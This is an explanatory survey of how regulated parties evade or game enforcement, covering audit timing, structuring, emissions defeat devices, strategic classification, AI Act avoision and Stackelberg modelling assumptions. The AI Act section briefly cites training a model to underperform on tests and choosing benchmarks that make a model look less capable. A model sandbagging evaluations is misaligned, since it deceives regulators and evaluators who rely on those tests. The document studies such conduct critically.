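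The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories, so local governments also have a reason to lower pollution on monitored days. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely on those days to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. According to the American Economic Association, the difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was largest in areas with a lot of wood processing and mining. Wood-product factories often run below full capacity, which Zou suggests makes it easier for them to cut back for a day.

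Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity. The EPA estimates that it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Across roughly 600 sites, the difference is about $12 million a year. The EPA had rejected random monitoring dates because of their administrative cost.

### When the audits stop coming

Evaders can also learn from the absence of inspections. A firm that goes a long time without an audit may conclude that the inspector lacks the staff, access or legal powers to carry one out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) shows that this belief can undermine deterrence even when the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

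In his model, a constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, but even high effort doesn't guarantee an audit. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, but not which kind of inspector it faces. Even with low effort, a functioning inspector audits more often than a constrained one, so each time no audit takes place, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

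In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, while a functioning one audits 20% of the time with low effort and 80% with high effort. The firm at first thinks the two types are equally likely. If it expects high effort from a functioning inspector, it puts the chance of an audit at 41%. An audit finds 90% of violations, and in a single period the firm complies only if it thinks the chance of an audit is above 22%.

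After one missed audit, the odds that the inspector is constrained rise from even to 4.9 to 1 (0.98/0.20). The audit rate the firm expects drops to 15%, so in a one-period game it would now violate. A functioning inspector who anticipates this has a strong incentive to work hard, but the firm cannot see the effort. Each further missed audit lowers the expected rate again, even though the inspector's capacity has not changed. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

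If violating can end a profitable relationship with the regulator, a firm may comply for longer. Lukyanov proves that even then, a long enough run of missed audits always produces the trap, provided that the firm is not too likely to be one that complies whatever happens. In the example, the proof requires 61 missed audits in a row if the players value the next period half as much as the present one, and 575 if they value it 90% as much. The trap may begin much sooner, but the theorem does not establish when, or how often firms fall into it.

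A single audit can restore much of the deterrence lost when an audit is missed. In the example, an audit under high effort cuts the odds that the inspector is constrained to one-fortieth of their previous value. After one missed audit and one completed audit, the firm expects the next audit with 71% probability. But an audit that finds nothing also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which may reduce the inspector's effort later.

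An agency can also protect itself by making its capacity steadier. Suppose the constrained inspector could audit 10% of the time and the functioning one at most 72%. The firm would still see a 41% chance of an audit at first, but after one missed audit it would see a 25% chance of the next one instead of 15%, which is enough to deter it in a single period. Lukyanov proves that this advantage holds after any number of missed audits, as long as a functioning inspector keeps up high effort. In practice, an agency might achieve this by sharing staff among offices, so that no office is ever left almost unable to act.

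The model is not based on data, and it depends on firms knowing when an audit could have happened but did not. It also assumes that a detected violation ends the relationship, which fits the loss of a licence better than a routine fine. Still, it qualifies the lesson of the Chilean trial, that evaders learn what inspectors miss when visits repeat the same checks. If the gaps between visits are long, evaders may also infer that nobody is able to come.

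### Adjustment, cycle or race

Some writers on sanctions think this kind of learning never ends. In *Winning the Race of the Red Queen*, Doran (2025) compares US sanctions on Russia and Iran to the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Doran argues that sanctioned states find ways around each new measure, which forces the United States to spend more and more to achieve the same effect.

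Doran wrote the monograph for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and argues in it for tougher enforcement. It draws on official documents, interviews and lists of sanctioned companies, and concentrates on two countries that have had years to adapt. Such cases can show that evaders responded to sanctions, but they are much weaker evidence of a race between enforcers and evaders, because they do not show how the same evaders would have behaved if enforcement had stayed the same.

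At least two other patterns could look like a race. In a one-time adjustment, evaders find a way around a measure, its effect drops, and nothing further happens. The polluters in Zou's study needed little more than a one-time adjustment, because the EPA kept publishing its monitoring dates in advance. In a cycle like the one in the replicator equations, both sides keep changing their behaviour, but they return to old methods instead of inventing new ones. A long list of moves and countermoves is therefore not enough to establish a race.

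The growing number of sanctioned companies doesn't prove that evaders are learning. Evaders might be setting up new companies as fast as the authorities list the old ones, but the authorities might also be slowly uncovering networks that have existed from the start. And if the authorities catch the clumsy evaders first, those who remain will be more skilled on average, even if none of them has learned anything.

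A better test would apply one year's detection methods to records of evasion from earlier and later years, using cases that came to light by other means. In a race, methods from 2022 would catch many evaders from 2021, fewer from 2023 and fewer still from 2025. After a one-time adjustment, the detection rate would drop once and then stay level. In a cycle, it would recover as evaders returned to old methods. Researchers would also need a comparison group whose enforcement did not change, to separate responses to enforcement from general changes in trade and technology. They could also look at spending, which in a race would keep rising on both sides while successful evasion showed no lasting trend.

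The Chilean trial has a comparison group but covers only a month, long enough to show vendors adjusting to inspections but too short to show several rounds of response on each side. Doran's cases span years, but without a comparison group. He mainly recommends greater use of secondary sanctions, which penalise banks and companies in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned party and which he considers harder to evade. But if evaders adapt to every measure, they should adapt to secondary sanctions too, so the case for these sanctions depends on evidence that their effect fades more slowly.

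## Meeting the measure without meeting the rule's purpose

The evaders described so far broke a rule and tried to escape detection. A regulated party can also satisfy everything the agency measures and still cause the harm the rule exists to prevent. There are three main ways to do this:

- In threshold gaming, it arranges its conduct to fall just on the permitted side of a measured line.
- In test-specific behaviour, it behaves well only under test.
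- In harm shifting, it reduces the harm that the agency measures and lets other harm continue or grow.

The deterrence condition is of little use against any of them. An audit that only repeats a measurement the developer has arranged to pass has almost no chance of finding anything, so neither more audits nor higher fines will deter the developer.

### Deposits just under a limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers avoid a report by splitting a larger sum into smaller deposits, which US law calls structuring. *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged*, from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes one case. Over five months in 2007, the owner of a limousine business made about 15 cash deposits totaling about $140,000. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900,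 and none reached $10,000. Once he handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 for two different accounts, then took $100 out of each when the teller began to fill in a report. A judge convicted him on one of two counts, although prosecutors had no sign that the money came from crime.

The ban in the U.S. Code applies only if the customer's purpose is to evade the reporting requirement, so the amounts alone do not prove an offence. In *Appendix G* of its manual for bank examiners, the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, warns against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. The ban turns a kind of avoidance into evasion, so penalties can deter it.

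A defendant's purpose is harder to prove than the amount of cash involved. In 1994 the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the ruling disrupted pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of that knowledge. Congress removed the requirement later that year. In the limousine case, prosecutors had to show only that the owner knew about the reports and split his cash to avoid them.

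Buell argues in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* that examining a person's state of mind is the most promising response to this kind of conduct. He finds serious faults in three alternatives. Tolerating the conduct is a mistake if much of the harmful activity moves to the edge of what the rule covers. Adding one narrow rule after another is burdensome and can leave the law lagging behind evasion. Broad standards punish some people who don't deserve it and give officials too much discretion.

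Changing the reporting limit does not solve the problem either. The $10,000 limit dates from 1970, and lawmakers from both parties want a higher one, as Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. A higher limit would spare banks many reports on ordinary business, but customers who split their cash would make fewer, larger deposits that were still below the limit.

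### Cars that recognise the test

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel vehicles that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. They would have passed any further laboratory tests of the same kind. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015.

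The Volkswagen case was clear because the software recognised the test, but a car that merely works best under the test's conditions is harder to judge. In July 2026 England's High Court ruled on this question in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, which covered claims by about 1.6 million people against carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. The claimants alleged roughly 40 illegal devices in 20 sample vehicles. According to the court, they said about seven of these recognised the test and the rest worked well in it but less well outside it.

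Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test. The court held that an illegal "defeat device" must sense the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it, so worse performance on the road was not enough to make a device illegal.

Only two devices failed this standard, and in both cases the court relied heavily on how the device worked. According to Constable's (2026) summary in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a coolant device in a Mercedes car ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the test itself at the temperatures the test allowed. A Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two, mainly to reduce noise and soot. However, the conditions that activated it matched the motorway part of the laboratory test, and it ran for only one second in a road test.

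The claimants say a broader definition would have covered 12 of the 20 sample vehicles instead of three. Their lawyers said courts elsewhere in Europe read the law more broadly (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026) and that they would seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Under the July ruling, a rule based on purpose covers a device built to recognise the test but not an engine tuned to the test's conditions, even if both pollute equally on the road.

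### A model of people who adapt to the rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their features to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits students on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

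Their model is a leader-follower game. A decision-maker, called Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each person on the basis of features x. The person, called Contestant, may then change x to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes features only if the cheapest way to gain acceptance costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

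A cost can be added to a simple example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). Suppose that people who score at least 50 deserve acceptance, and each extra point costs 0.8. If Jury sets the bar at 50, people who score 48 or 49 pay to reach it, and Jury wrongly accepts them. If Jury sets the bar at 52, someone with 49 would have to pay 2.4 to reach it and gives up. People with 50 or 51 pay to reach 52, so every decision is correct. The paper points out that people who deserved acceptance all along have to pay for this accuracy.

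A stricter bar also works only if Jury knows what gaming costs. If some people can buy points at half the price, those with 48 or 49 can reach 52 for 1.6 or 1.2, and Jury accepts them again. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of cost functions, including those that equal the value of the new features minus that of the old. For some other cost functions, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close unless the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it classified messages better than a standard method even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the cost of gaming was wrong.

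Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate an unpublished rule from the data they can see. Their mistakes can harm the decision-maker too. If the bar is 52, a deserving person who scores 50 and believes the bar is 51 will work to gain one point and still be rejected.

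The model's main limitation for regulation is its assumption that changing a person's features never changes what they deserve. Buying unread books doesn't make a child a better student, but a factory that installs a filter to pass an inspection does pollute less. An agency therefore has to find out whether firms that respond to a rule have changed their conduct or only their measurements.

### Do clearer rules bring firms closer to the line?

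Some governments are trying to write rules that software can apply directly. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) used a simulation to study whether such rules are easier to game.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. A firm chooses among seven strategies, from exceeding the standard to openly breaking it. The cheaper strategies generally leave less margin below the legal limit and cause more harm. Firms learn from their own profits through simple reinforcement learning and copy profitable competitors. Customers respond to price, quality, reputation and perceived risk.

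The simulation has two measures of how many firms are near the limit. Conduct boundary mass is the share of firms whose actual risk is at or just below it:

B = (number of firms with 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε) / N,

where θ is the limit, r a firm's risk, N the number of firms and ε the width of the band. With a starting limit of 0.58 and a band of 0.045, a firm counts if its risk is between 0.535 and 0.58. Signal boundary mass is the corresponding share in the regulator's imperfect measurements.

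The apparent and actual numbers of firms in the band can change independently. Suppose 40 of 100 firms are in the band, but measurement error scatters their scores so widely that only 28 appear to be. If the regulator starts to measure precisely, it will see 40, although no firm has moved.

An earlier version of the simulation had a related fault. It defined a firm's risk relative to the limit, so less measurement noise could make firms appear to cluster without any real change in behaviour. The final version gives each firm its own level of risk, which adjusts gradually, and models the regulator's measurement of it separately.

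He ran each of the five regimes 30 times, with the same 30 random seeds across regimes. The seeds fix the chance events in a run. The table gives averages over the last 30% of periods, after firms had had time to learn.

| Regime | Conduct boundary mass | Signal boundary mass | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Clear rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
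| Clear rule with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Clear rule with a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Clear rule with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

The clear rule raised both measures, so firms did move towards the limit. But the signal measure rose almost three times as much, and a regulator who looked only at measurements would have greatly overestimated the change.

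Under ordinary updates, the regulator changes the limit and the audit rate when it sees more harm or clustering. These updates changed the conduct boundary mass by only −0.002 compared with a fixed clear rule (95% interval −0.008 to 0.003), because many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better but changed its rules about 13 times as much as the one making ordinary updates.

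The anti-gaming regime randomly varies the margin used for audits and adds an outcome check, which can trigger intervention when a firm's conduct appears harmful even if the firm is within the limit. The regime cut conduct boundary mass by 0.032 and harm by 0.025 without raising the expected number of audits. But most firms kept gaming, and the share using what He classes as edge strategies fell only from 87% to 80%.

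To find out which part mattered, He removed the parts one at a time in 12 runs each.

| Version | Conduct boundary mass | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| All anti-gaming measures | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| No random margin | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| No outcome check | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| More audits only | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The outcome check accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harm. Raising the audit rate from 12% to 16% achieved much less than the full set of measures. But the comparison is less fair than "the same audit budget" suggests, because the anti-gaming regulator also receives noisy and partly late information about harm that a real agency would have to pay for. It also intervenes more than twice as often as under the fixed clear rule, and each intervention takes staff time.

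The effect of clear rules also depends on how He's simulation defines clarity. A clearer rule makes measurements more precise, but it also helps firms adjust faster, makes them copy each other more and increases the harm from loopholes. When only the measurements became more precise, conduct boundary mass was 0.376, only slightly higher than under the ambiguous rule. Much of the result therefore comes from assumptions about how firms would use a clear rule, and the simulation provides no evidence for those assumptions.

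When the band was widened to 0.080, the anti-gaming measures no longer reduced conduct boundary mass, because the band then included firms that complied with some margin. Firms over the limit also caused some of the harm. They made up 27% of firms under the fixed clear rule and 22% under the ambiguous one.

The simulation produced 2.88 million rows of data, one for each firm in each period, but none of the firms are real. The significance tests show that the results are not accidents of particular random seeds. However, the costs, profits and harms are values He chose to make the mechanism visible, not to match any industry. The simulation also leaves out courts, lobbying and legal advice. It shows that clearer rules can draw firms towards a limit under these assumptions. Testing whether this happens in practice would require a study of real firms before and after a regulator made its rules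 machine-readable.

### Reports that leave people out

A firm can also keep a false figure from attracting attention by basing it on fewer people. Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, in which one firm misreported only between audits, includes a firm that does this during audits.

In each of 12 rounds, the firm reports a rate p and the number of people n that it covers. On an audited round, the auditor flags the report if it differs from the true rate by more than

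1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This standard allowance for sampling error grows as the sample shrinks. For a reported rate of 50%, it is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and 9.8 with 100. An overstatement of 5 points therefore fails with the larger sample but passes with the smaller one.

A firm in the benchmark can misreport in five ways. It can report a figure that is two rounds old, report the highest of five estimates, or use one of the three methods in the table below. The table shows whether each audit policy catches the firm.

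| Audit policy | Overstates by 5 points, full sample | Overstates by 5 points, small sample | Honest only when audited, dates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Every third round | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Four random rounds | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| More audits after a suspicious gap | Caught | Missed | Missed |

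The last policy detects the gap in the small sample and audits eight of the 12 rounds, but it never flags the firm because each audit applies the same wide allowance. Only the minimum sample size requirement flags the firm, but it would also flag a firm that legitimately serves few people.

Burnat and Davidson also multiply each overstatement by the number of people it affects. With audits every third round, the firm that uses the full sample scores 400 on unaudited rounds for people inside its report and 0 for people outside it. The firm with the small sample scores 39 inside and 534 outside. An auditor who tracked only the people in the report would record a 90% improvement.

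The benchmark tests fixed strategies rather than firms that choose whichever strategy pays best, and its auditor always knows the true rate. Burnat and Davidson also chose numbers at which the small-sample trick works. The results therefore show which audit rules a given trick can defeat, but not how often firms use it.

### Effort where the audit can see it

A developer may shift harm without misreporting anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an audit that uses differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to published statistics that they reveal little about any one person. An overall privacy budget limits how accurate these statistics can be, so an auditor who measures harm to one group more precisely must measure it less precisely for another.

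The auditor announces how it will divide its privacy budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations among groups. Together these give each group a visibility score η between 0 and 1. If the developer makes an effort m to protect a group, the harm to that group falls from h to h × e^(−m). In the simplest version, effort costs m²/2, and the developer minimises the total over all groups of

η × h × e^(−m) + m²/2.

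The developer cares only about harm that the audit is likely to expose, so it makes more effort for the more visible groups.

In one example, three groups each start with harm of 1, and society weights harm to the first group three times as heavily as harm to either of the others. If the auditor treats the groups equally, the developer reduces harm to 0.84 in each. If the auditor concentrates on the first group, harm falls to 0.69 there but only to 0.95 in each of the others. Compared with equal treatment, this lowers total weighted harm from 4.19 to 3.97 but raises total unweighted harm slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, so it is an improvement only if the weights are right.

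Uneven visibility can also increase total harm without saving the developer any money. Suppose two groups start with the same harm, and the developer's budget covers an effort of 1 for each, which leaves 37% of the harm in both. If one group is about two and a half times as visible as the other, a developer that still spends its whole budget might choose efforts of 1.2 and 0.75. These cost the same but leave 30% and 47% of the harm. The total is higher because each additional unit of effort for the same group achieves less. Burnat and Davidson prove that in this two-group setting, the developer's response always worsens their measure of poorly observed harm if the measure gives harm to the less visible group at least as much weight as harm to the other. In other settings, the response may improve that measure.

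They also show that when noise obscures one group's statistic more than another's, shifting some of the privacy budget to that group can work better than auditing each group in proportion to its initial harm. In their simulations with unequal societal weights, a method that anticipated the developer's response reduced the measure by 13–20% compared with dividing resources according to those weights.

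The model assumes that the developer knows the auditor's plan and cannot tamper with the statistics. Burnat and Davidson do not claim that regulators already audit AI systems this way, and nobody has tested whether developers would respond as the model assumes. But even without privacy noise, any audit that examines some harms more closely than others gives a developer a reason to concentrate on the closely examined ones.

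### Between avoidance and evasion in the EU AI Act

These strategies often fall in the gray area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, which some legal scholars call "avoision". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists forms that avoision might take under the EU AI Act, including only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and benefits the firm economically. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, while the Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to reduce its duties without openly breaking the law.

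They sort the strategies by which part of the law the firm tries to use, and give an earlier example of each from another field.

| Target | What the firm tries to do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Escape the law altogether | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetically modified organisms did not cover |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research |
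| Categories | Fall into a less regulated class | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

An AI firm might try to escape the Act's scope by placing a human decision between its system and the people affected, or keeping the system outside the EU. It might seek an exemption by presenting commercial work as research, or releasing a model that is open source in little more than name. Because the Act's categories depend on the type of AI, its level of risk and the firm's role, a firm might also present an educational product as a general-purpose model, choose benchmarks that make a model look less capable, or leave the heaviest duties to another company in the supply chain.

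Some of these tactics may violate even the letter of the law. Yew and colleagues include training a model to underperform on tests, which they compare to Volkswagen's software. That software was illegal, and a regulator could treat a deliberately weakened test result as deception too. Courts may also reject a firm's reading of a rule. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to processing on remote servers, a court refused to dismiss the case.

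The list consists of hypotheses, supported mostly by comparisons with other fields, because little record existed of how firms were responding to the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote. They suggest clarifying that the Act still covers a system with a human or simple software placed around it, setting technical standards for what counts as open source, and having independent bodies assess risk. They also note that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. A smaller model that really is safer would serve the Act's purpose even if its developer built it only to avoid the rules for larger models.

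## How simple adversary models produce unrealistic equilibria

Firms can respond to a rule in more ways than any model can include, so modellers simplify the evader. Some simplifications only make a prediction less precise, but others force an extreme result, in which everyone complies, everyone violates, or the best policy is one no government would adopt.

### Developers who never react

The crudest assumption is that developers violate at a fixed rate whatever the agency does. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Under this assumption, the agency in the running example should inspect everyone if 30% of developers violate and no one if 10% do. Neither plan would last once developers responded to it.

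Some simulations contain a less obvious version, in which people react only after an audit has caught them. In *On the role of backauditing for tax evasion* (2012), selfish taxpayers all start out evading. The authorities audit 5% of them per period, and an audit forces a taxpayer to comply for a while. Evasion at first falls by only five percentage points per period, because an audit changes the behaviour of only the taxpayer audited. *Controlling tax evasion fluctuations* (2008) places taxpayers on a grid where neighbours influence one another. Auditing 0.5% of them is enough to make most comply, yet auditing 90% under the heaviest penalty does not end evasion. A developer in the running example would ignore a 0.5% audit rate and comply at 90%.

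A modeller can test for this fault by announcing a higher audit rate in the simulation but delaying the first audit. If violations stay the same until the first developer is caught, the model includes punishment but no deterrence.

### Identical developers with the same information

Suppose instead that developers do react, but every one of them gains 10 from violating, faces a fine of 40 and knows the audit rate. They all violate when the audit rate is below 25% and comply when it is above. An agency that raised its rate from 24% to 26% would cut the violation rate from 100% to zero.

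The result is stranger when the agency and developers learn from the previous period. Suppose the agency audits 40% of developers after a period with many violations and 10% otherwise, and developers expect the previous period's audit rate.

| Period | Rate developers expect | Developers violating | Actual audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
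| 4 | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The pattern repeats every four periods. Violation averages 50%, but it is never anywhere near 50% in any single period.

Firms in real industries don't all switch at once, because they differ in what they gain, what they know and how they weigh risk. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) looks for evidence in data that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. If they did, people would either move exactly to the cutoff or not move at all, so their scores would show a spike at the cutoff and a gap just below it. US credit scores from 2003 show neither at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can gain from fake reviews.

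This evidence is only suggestive, because a smooth distribution could also mean that few people manage to change their scores. But Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an example where the jump did appear. In New York's high school exit exams, the distribution of marks jumped at the pass mark while teachers graded the exams and could push students over it. The jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The assumption of perfect response therefore suits evaders who know the threshold and control the measurement, but it fails for most others.

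Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that the model's predictions are fragile. A rule is stable if a decision-maker who refits it to the data it produces has no reason to change it. In the earlier test-score example, where people with at least 50 points deserve acceptance, a bar of 52 is stable if everyone responds perfectly, because no deserving person remains below it.

Now suppose that one person in ten never adjusts, and that equal numbers of people start at each score. The decision-maker finds a few deserving people at 50 and 51 and lowers the bar to 50. Most people who score 48 or 49 then move up to 50, where they outnumber those who belong there, so the decision-maker raises the bar to 51. That leaves a few deserving people at 50, so the decision-maker lowers the bar again, and the cycle never ends. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that stable rules cease to exist when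 any share of the population, however small, does not respond strategically. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that macroeconomists have long criticised models built on one rational representative person.

### Ties that break in the agency's favour

A leader-follower model needs a rule for which reply the follower picks when several are equally good for it, as happens at an audit rate of exactly 25% in the running example. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the one the leader prefers. In a weak one, it picks the one that is worst for the leader.

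Optimising the audit rate leads the agency to a tie, where developers do equally well by complying or violating. Suppose again that each violation does harm of 5. Below 25%, every developer violates, and each extra audit raises the agency's payoff by 4, the reward for a catch minus the cost of the audit. Above 25%, every developer complies, and each extra audit lowers the payoff by 1. The best rate is therefore exactly 25%, where the tie occurs. With 100 developers, the agency's total payoff at that rate is −25 if they all comply and −400 if they all violate.

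Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that for almost all payoffs, if the leader's best plan requires randomness, the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. Modellers usually defend the assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour by citing von Stengel and Zamir, who show that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the predicted payoff by moving slightly off the tie. Both results hold, so the agency can nearly reach the predicted payoff but should not adopt the exact plan that the model recommends.

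Setting the inspection rate above the tie protects the agency only against errors smaller than that margin. If the agency commits to a rate of 26% because it believes that developers gain 10 from violating, it expects full compliance and a payoff of −26. But if they really gain 10.5, 5% more than it estimated, violating brings them a net 0.1 on average, so every developer violates and the agency's payoff is −396.

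Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build the margin into the solution by assuming that the follower considers every reply with a payoff less than δ below its best, and chooses the one that is worst for the leader. In the example, the agency then needs an audit rate of (10 + δ)/40, which is 26% for δ = 0.4 and 30% for δ = 2. A small margin usually reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. In simulated games with follower payoffs between −1 and 1, *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) found that the leader lost practically nothing with a margin of 0.001, 2% to 3% with a margin of 0.01, and between 21% and 39% with a margin of 0.1.

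Sometimes the agency cannot make the small move. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) considers a defender whose patrols each cover several targets, as an air marshal's schedule covers several flights. Slightly reducing coverage of one target also reduces coverage of others, so the defender may be unable to steer the attacker. In the paper's example, the defender's predicted payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3. The defender can get only about −2/3 by making small adjustments to that plan, and about −1/2 with a quite different plan. An agency that used the −1/3 figure to decide how many inspectors to hire would hire too few.

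The assumption is even harder to justify with several developers. Their replies may form more than one equilibrium, and the developers may all prefer another equilibrium to the one the agency likes best. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium.

### What each assumption buys

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* models loan applicants who can earn a credential or invent assets. An appendix sets out how much of the result depends on each assumption, which few papers do. The table paraphrases the appendix's main entries.

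| Assumption | What it makes possible | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants know the audit rates | Lying stops at a definite audit rate | Applicants respond to the rates they believe in |
| Detection depends on which claims are false, not on how false they are | Each liar needs to falsify only one claim | Several small lies can be safer than one large one |
| Penalties have a cap | There is a best mix of audits and penalties | Audits fall towards zero and penalties grow without limit |
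| Applicants don't switch from one false claim to another | One formula divides audits among all claims | The formula holds only for small changes |
| The loss from exposure is unrelated to the gain from lying | A uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose | The firm must know how the two vary together |
| Audits never accuse honest people | A simple formula gives the benefit of auditing | Too many audits do more harm than good |

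Capping penalties makes the solution finite but not informative. Unless false accusations harm the firm, its best penalty is whatever maximum the modeller chose, and doubling that maximum doubles the penalty and halves the audits. Becker's argument for maximal fines has the same weakness.

The model gives a more useful answer if it includes the harm that penalties do to falsely accused people. If that harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how much liars gain. When lying becomes more profitable, the firm should audit more and keep the penalty the same.

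### One way to evade

In a model with only one evasion route, closing that route ends evasion. Suppose that developers can either falsify a report or move the activity to an affiliate, and that each route brings them 10 but leads to a fine of 40 if audited. If the agency audits 30% of reports and no affiliates, developers comply fully in a model that includes only reports. When the model includes both routes, every developer uses an affiliate and violations stay at 100%. To deter violations, the agency has to audit more than 25% on each route. The Chilean fish vendors also had more than one way to evade enforcement.

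When people can evade by several routes, the value of auditing one route also depends on how heavily the others are audited. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* considers people whose gains on two routes are independent and spread evenly between zero and the loss from being caught. If they could use only one route, auditing it at 50% would deter half of them. If they can use either, auditing both at 50% deters only a quarter. Raising one rate to 100% then deters another quarter, but it would deter nobody if the other route were unaudited. With many overlapping routes and a fixed number of inspections, no known method finds the best allocation efficiently in every case. Leaving out the extra routes makes the problem easy to solve, which may be why modellers do it.

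A related simplification is to assume that the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie. Suppose instead that falsifying one figure by the full amount carries a 40% risk of detection, and that the risk is proportional to the square of the amount. Splitting the lie equally between two figures then carries a 10% risk for each, or 19% in total if the risks are independent. The developer would do better to split the lie, so an agency that planned for one large falsification would be looking for the wrong kind of evasion.

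A modeller can test for this by adding a second route that is slightly worse for the evader. In the example, developers would still use affiliates even if doing so lowered their payoff by 1. If violations return to their old level, the model predicted compliance because it had left out that route.

### Hiding that costs nothing

If evaders can make a violation undetectable for free, audits find nothing and nobody pays a fine. Everyone therefore breaks the rules however often the agency audits, and the agency's best choice is to shut down. This conclusion follows from the assumption alone, so we learn nothing about enforcement from it.

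This result no longer holds if there is even a small chance of detection that hiding can't remove. Suppose that hiding is free, but one audit in five still finds a copy of the evidence, as in the earlier example of thorough audits. At an audit rate of 25% and a fine of 40, the expected fine for a violation is 25% × 20% × 40 = 2. A fine above 200 would deter a developer that gains 10 from violating, whereas no fine would if there were no copies to find. In simulations where larger lies are easier to detect, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* found that audits lost their value only when even large lies went undetected. In practice, concealment requires money, staff and secrecy, and it can fail if any of these is lacking.

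### A last period that everyone knows

Many models run for a fixed number of periods that every player knows. This rules out Bianco's bargain of no violations in return for no inspections. In the last period, neither side can lose future cooperation by breaking the bargain, so it fails. Nobody can then threaten to end it in the period before, so it fails there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. The bargain is therefore impossible whether the model lasts two years or 50, but it can be possible in a model with no known end.

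In other schemes, a known end date undermines compliance only in the last period. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, complying cost some firms 200, and the expected fine for a firm on the closely inspected list was 150. A firm with that cost on that list would violate in a known final period, since it would have no later period in which to benefit from a better record. One period earlier, complying would give it a 45% chance of saving 140 in the final period. That chance is worth 63, more than the 50 by which the cost of complying exceeds the expected fine, so the firm would comply then and in every earlier period. The experiment avoided the final-period problem because it ended at random.

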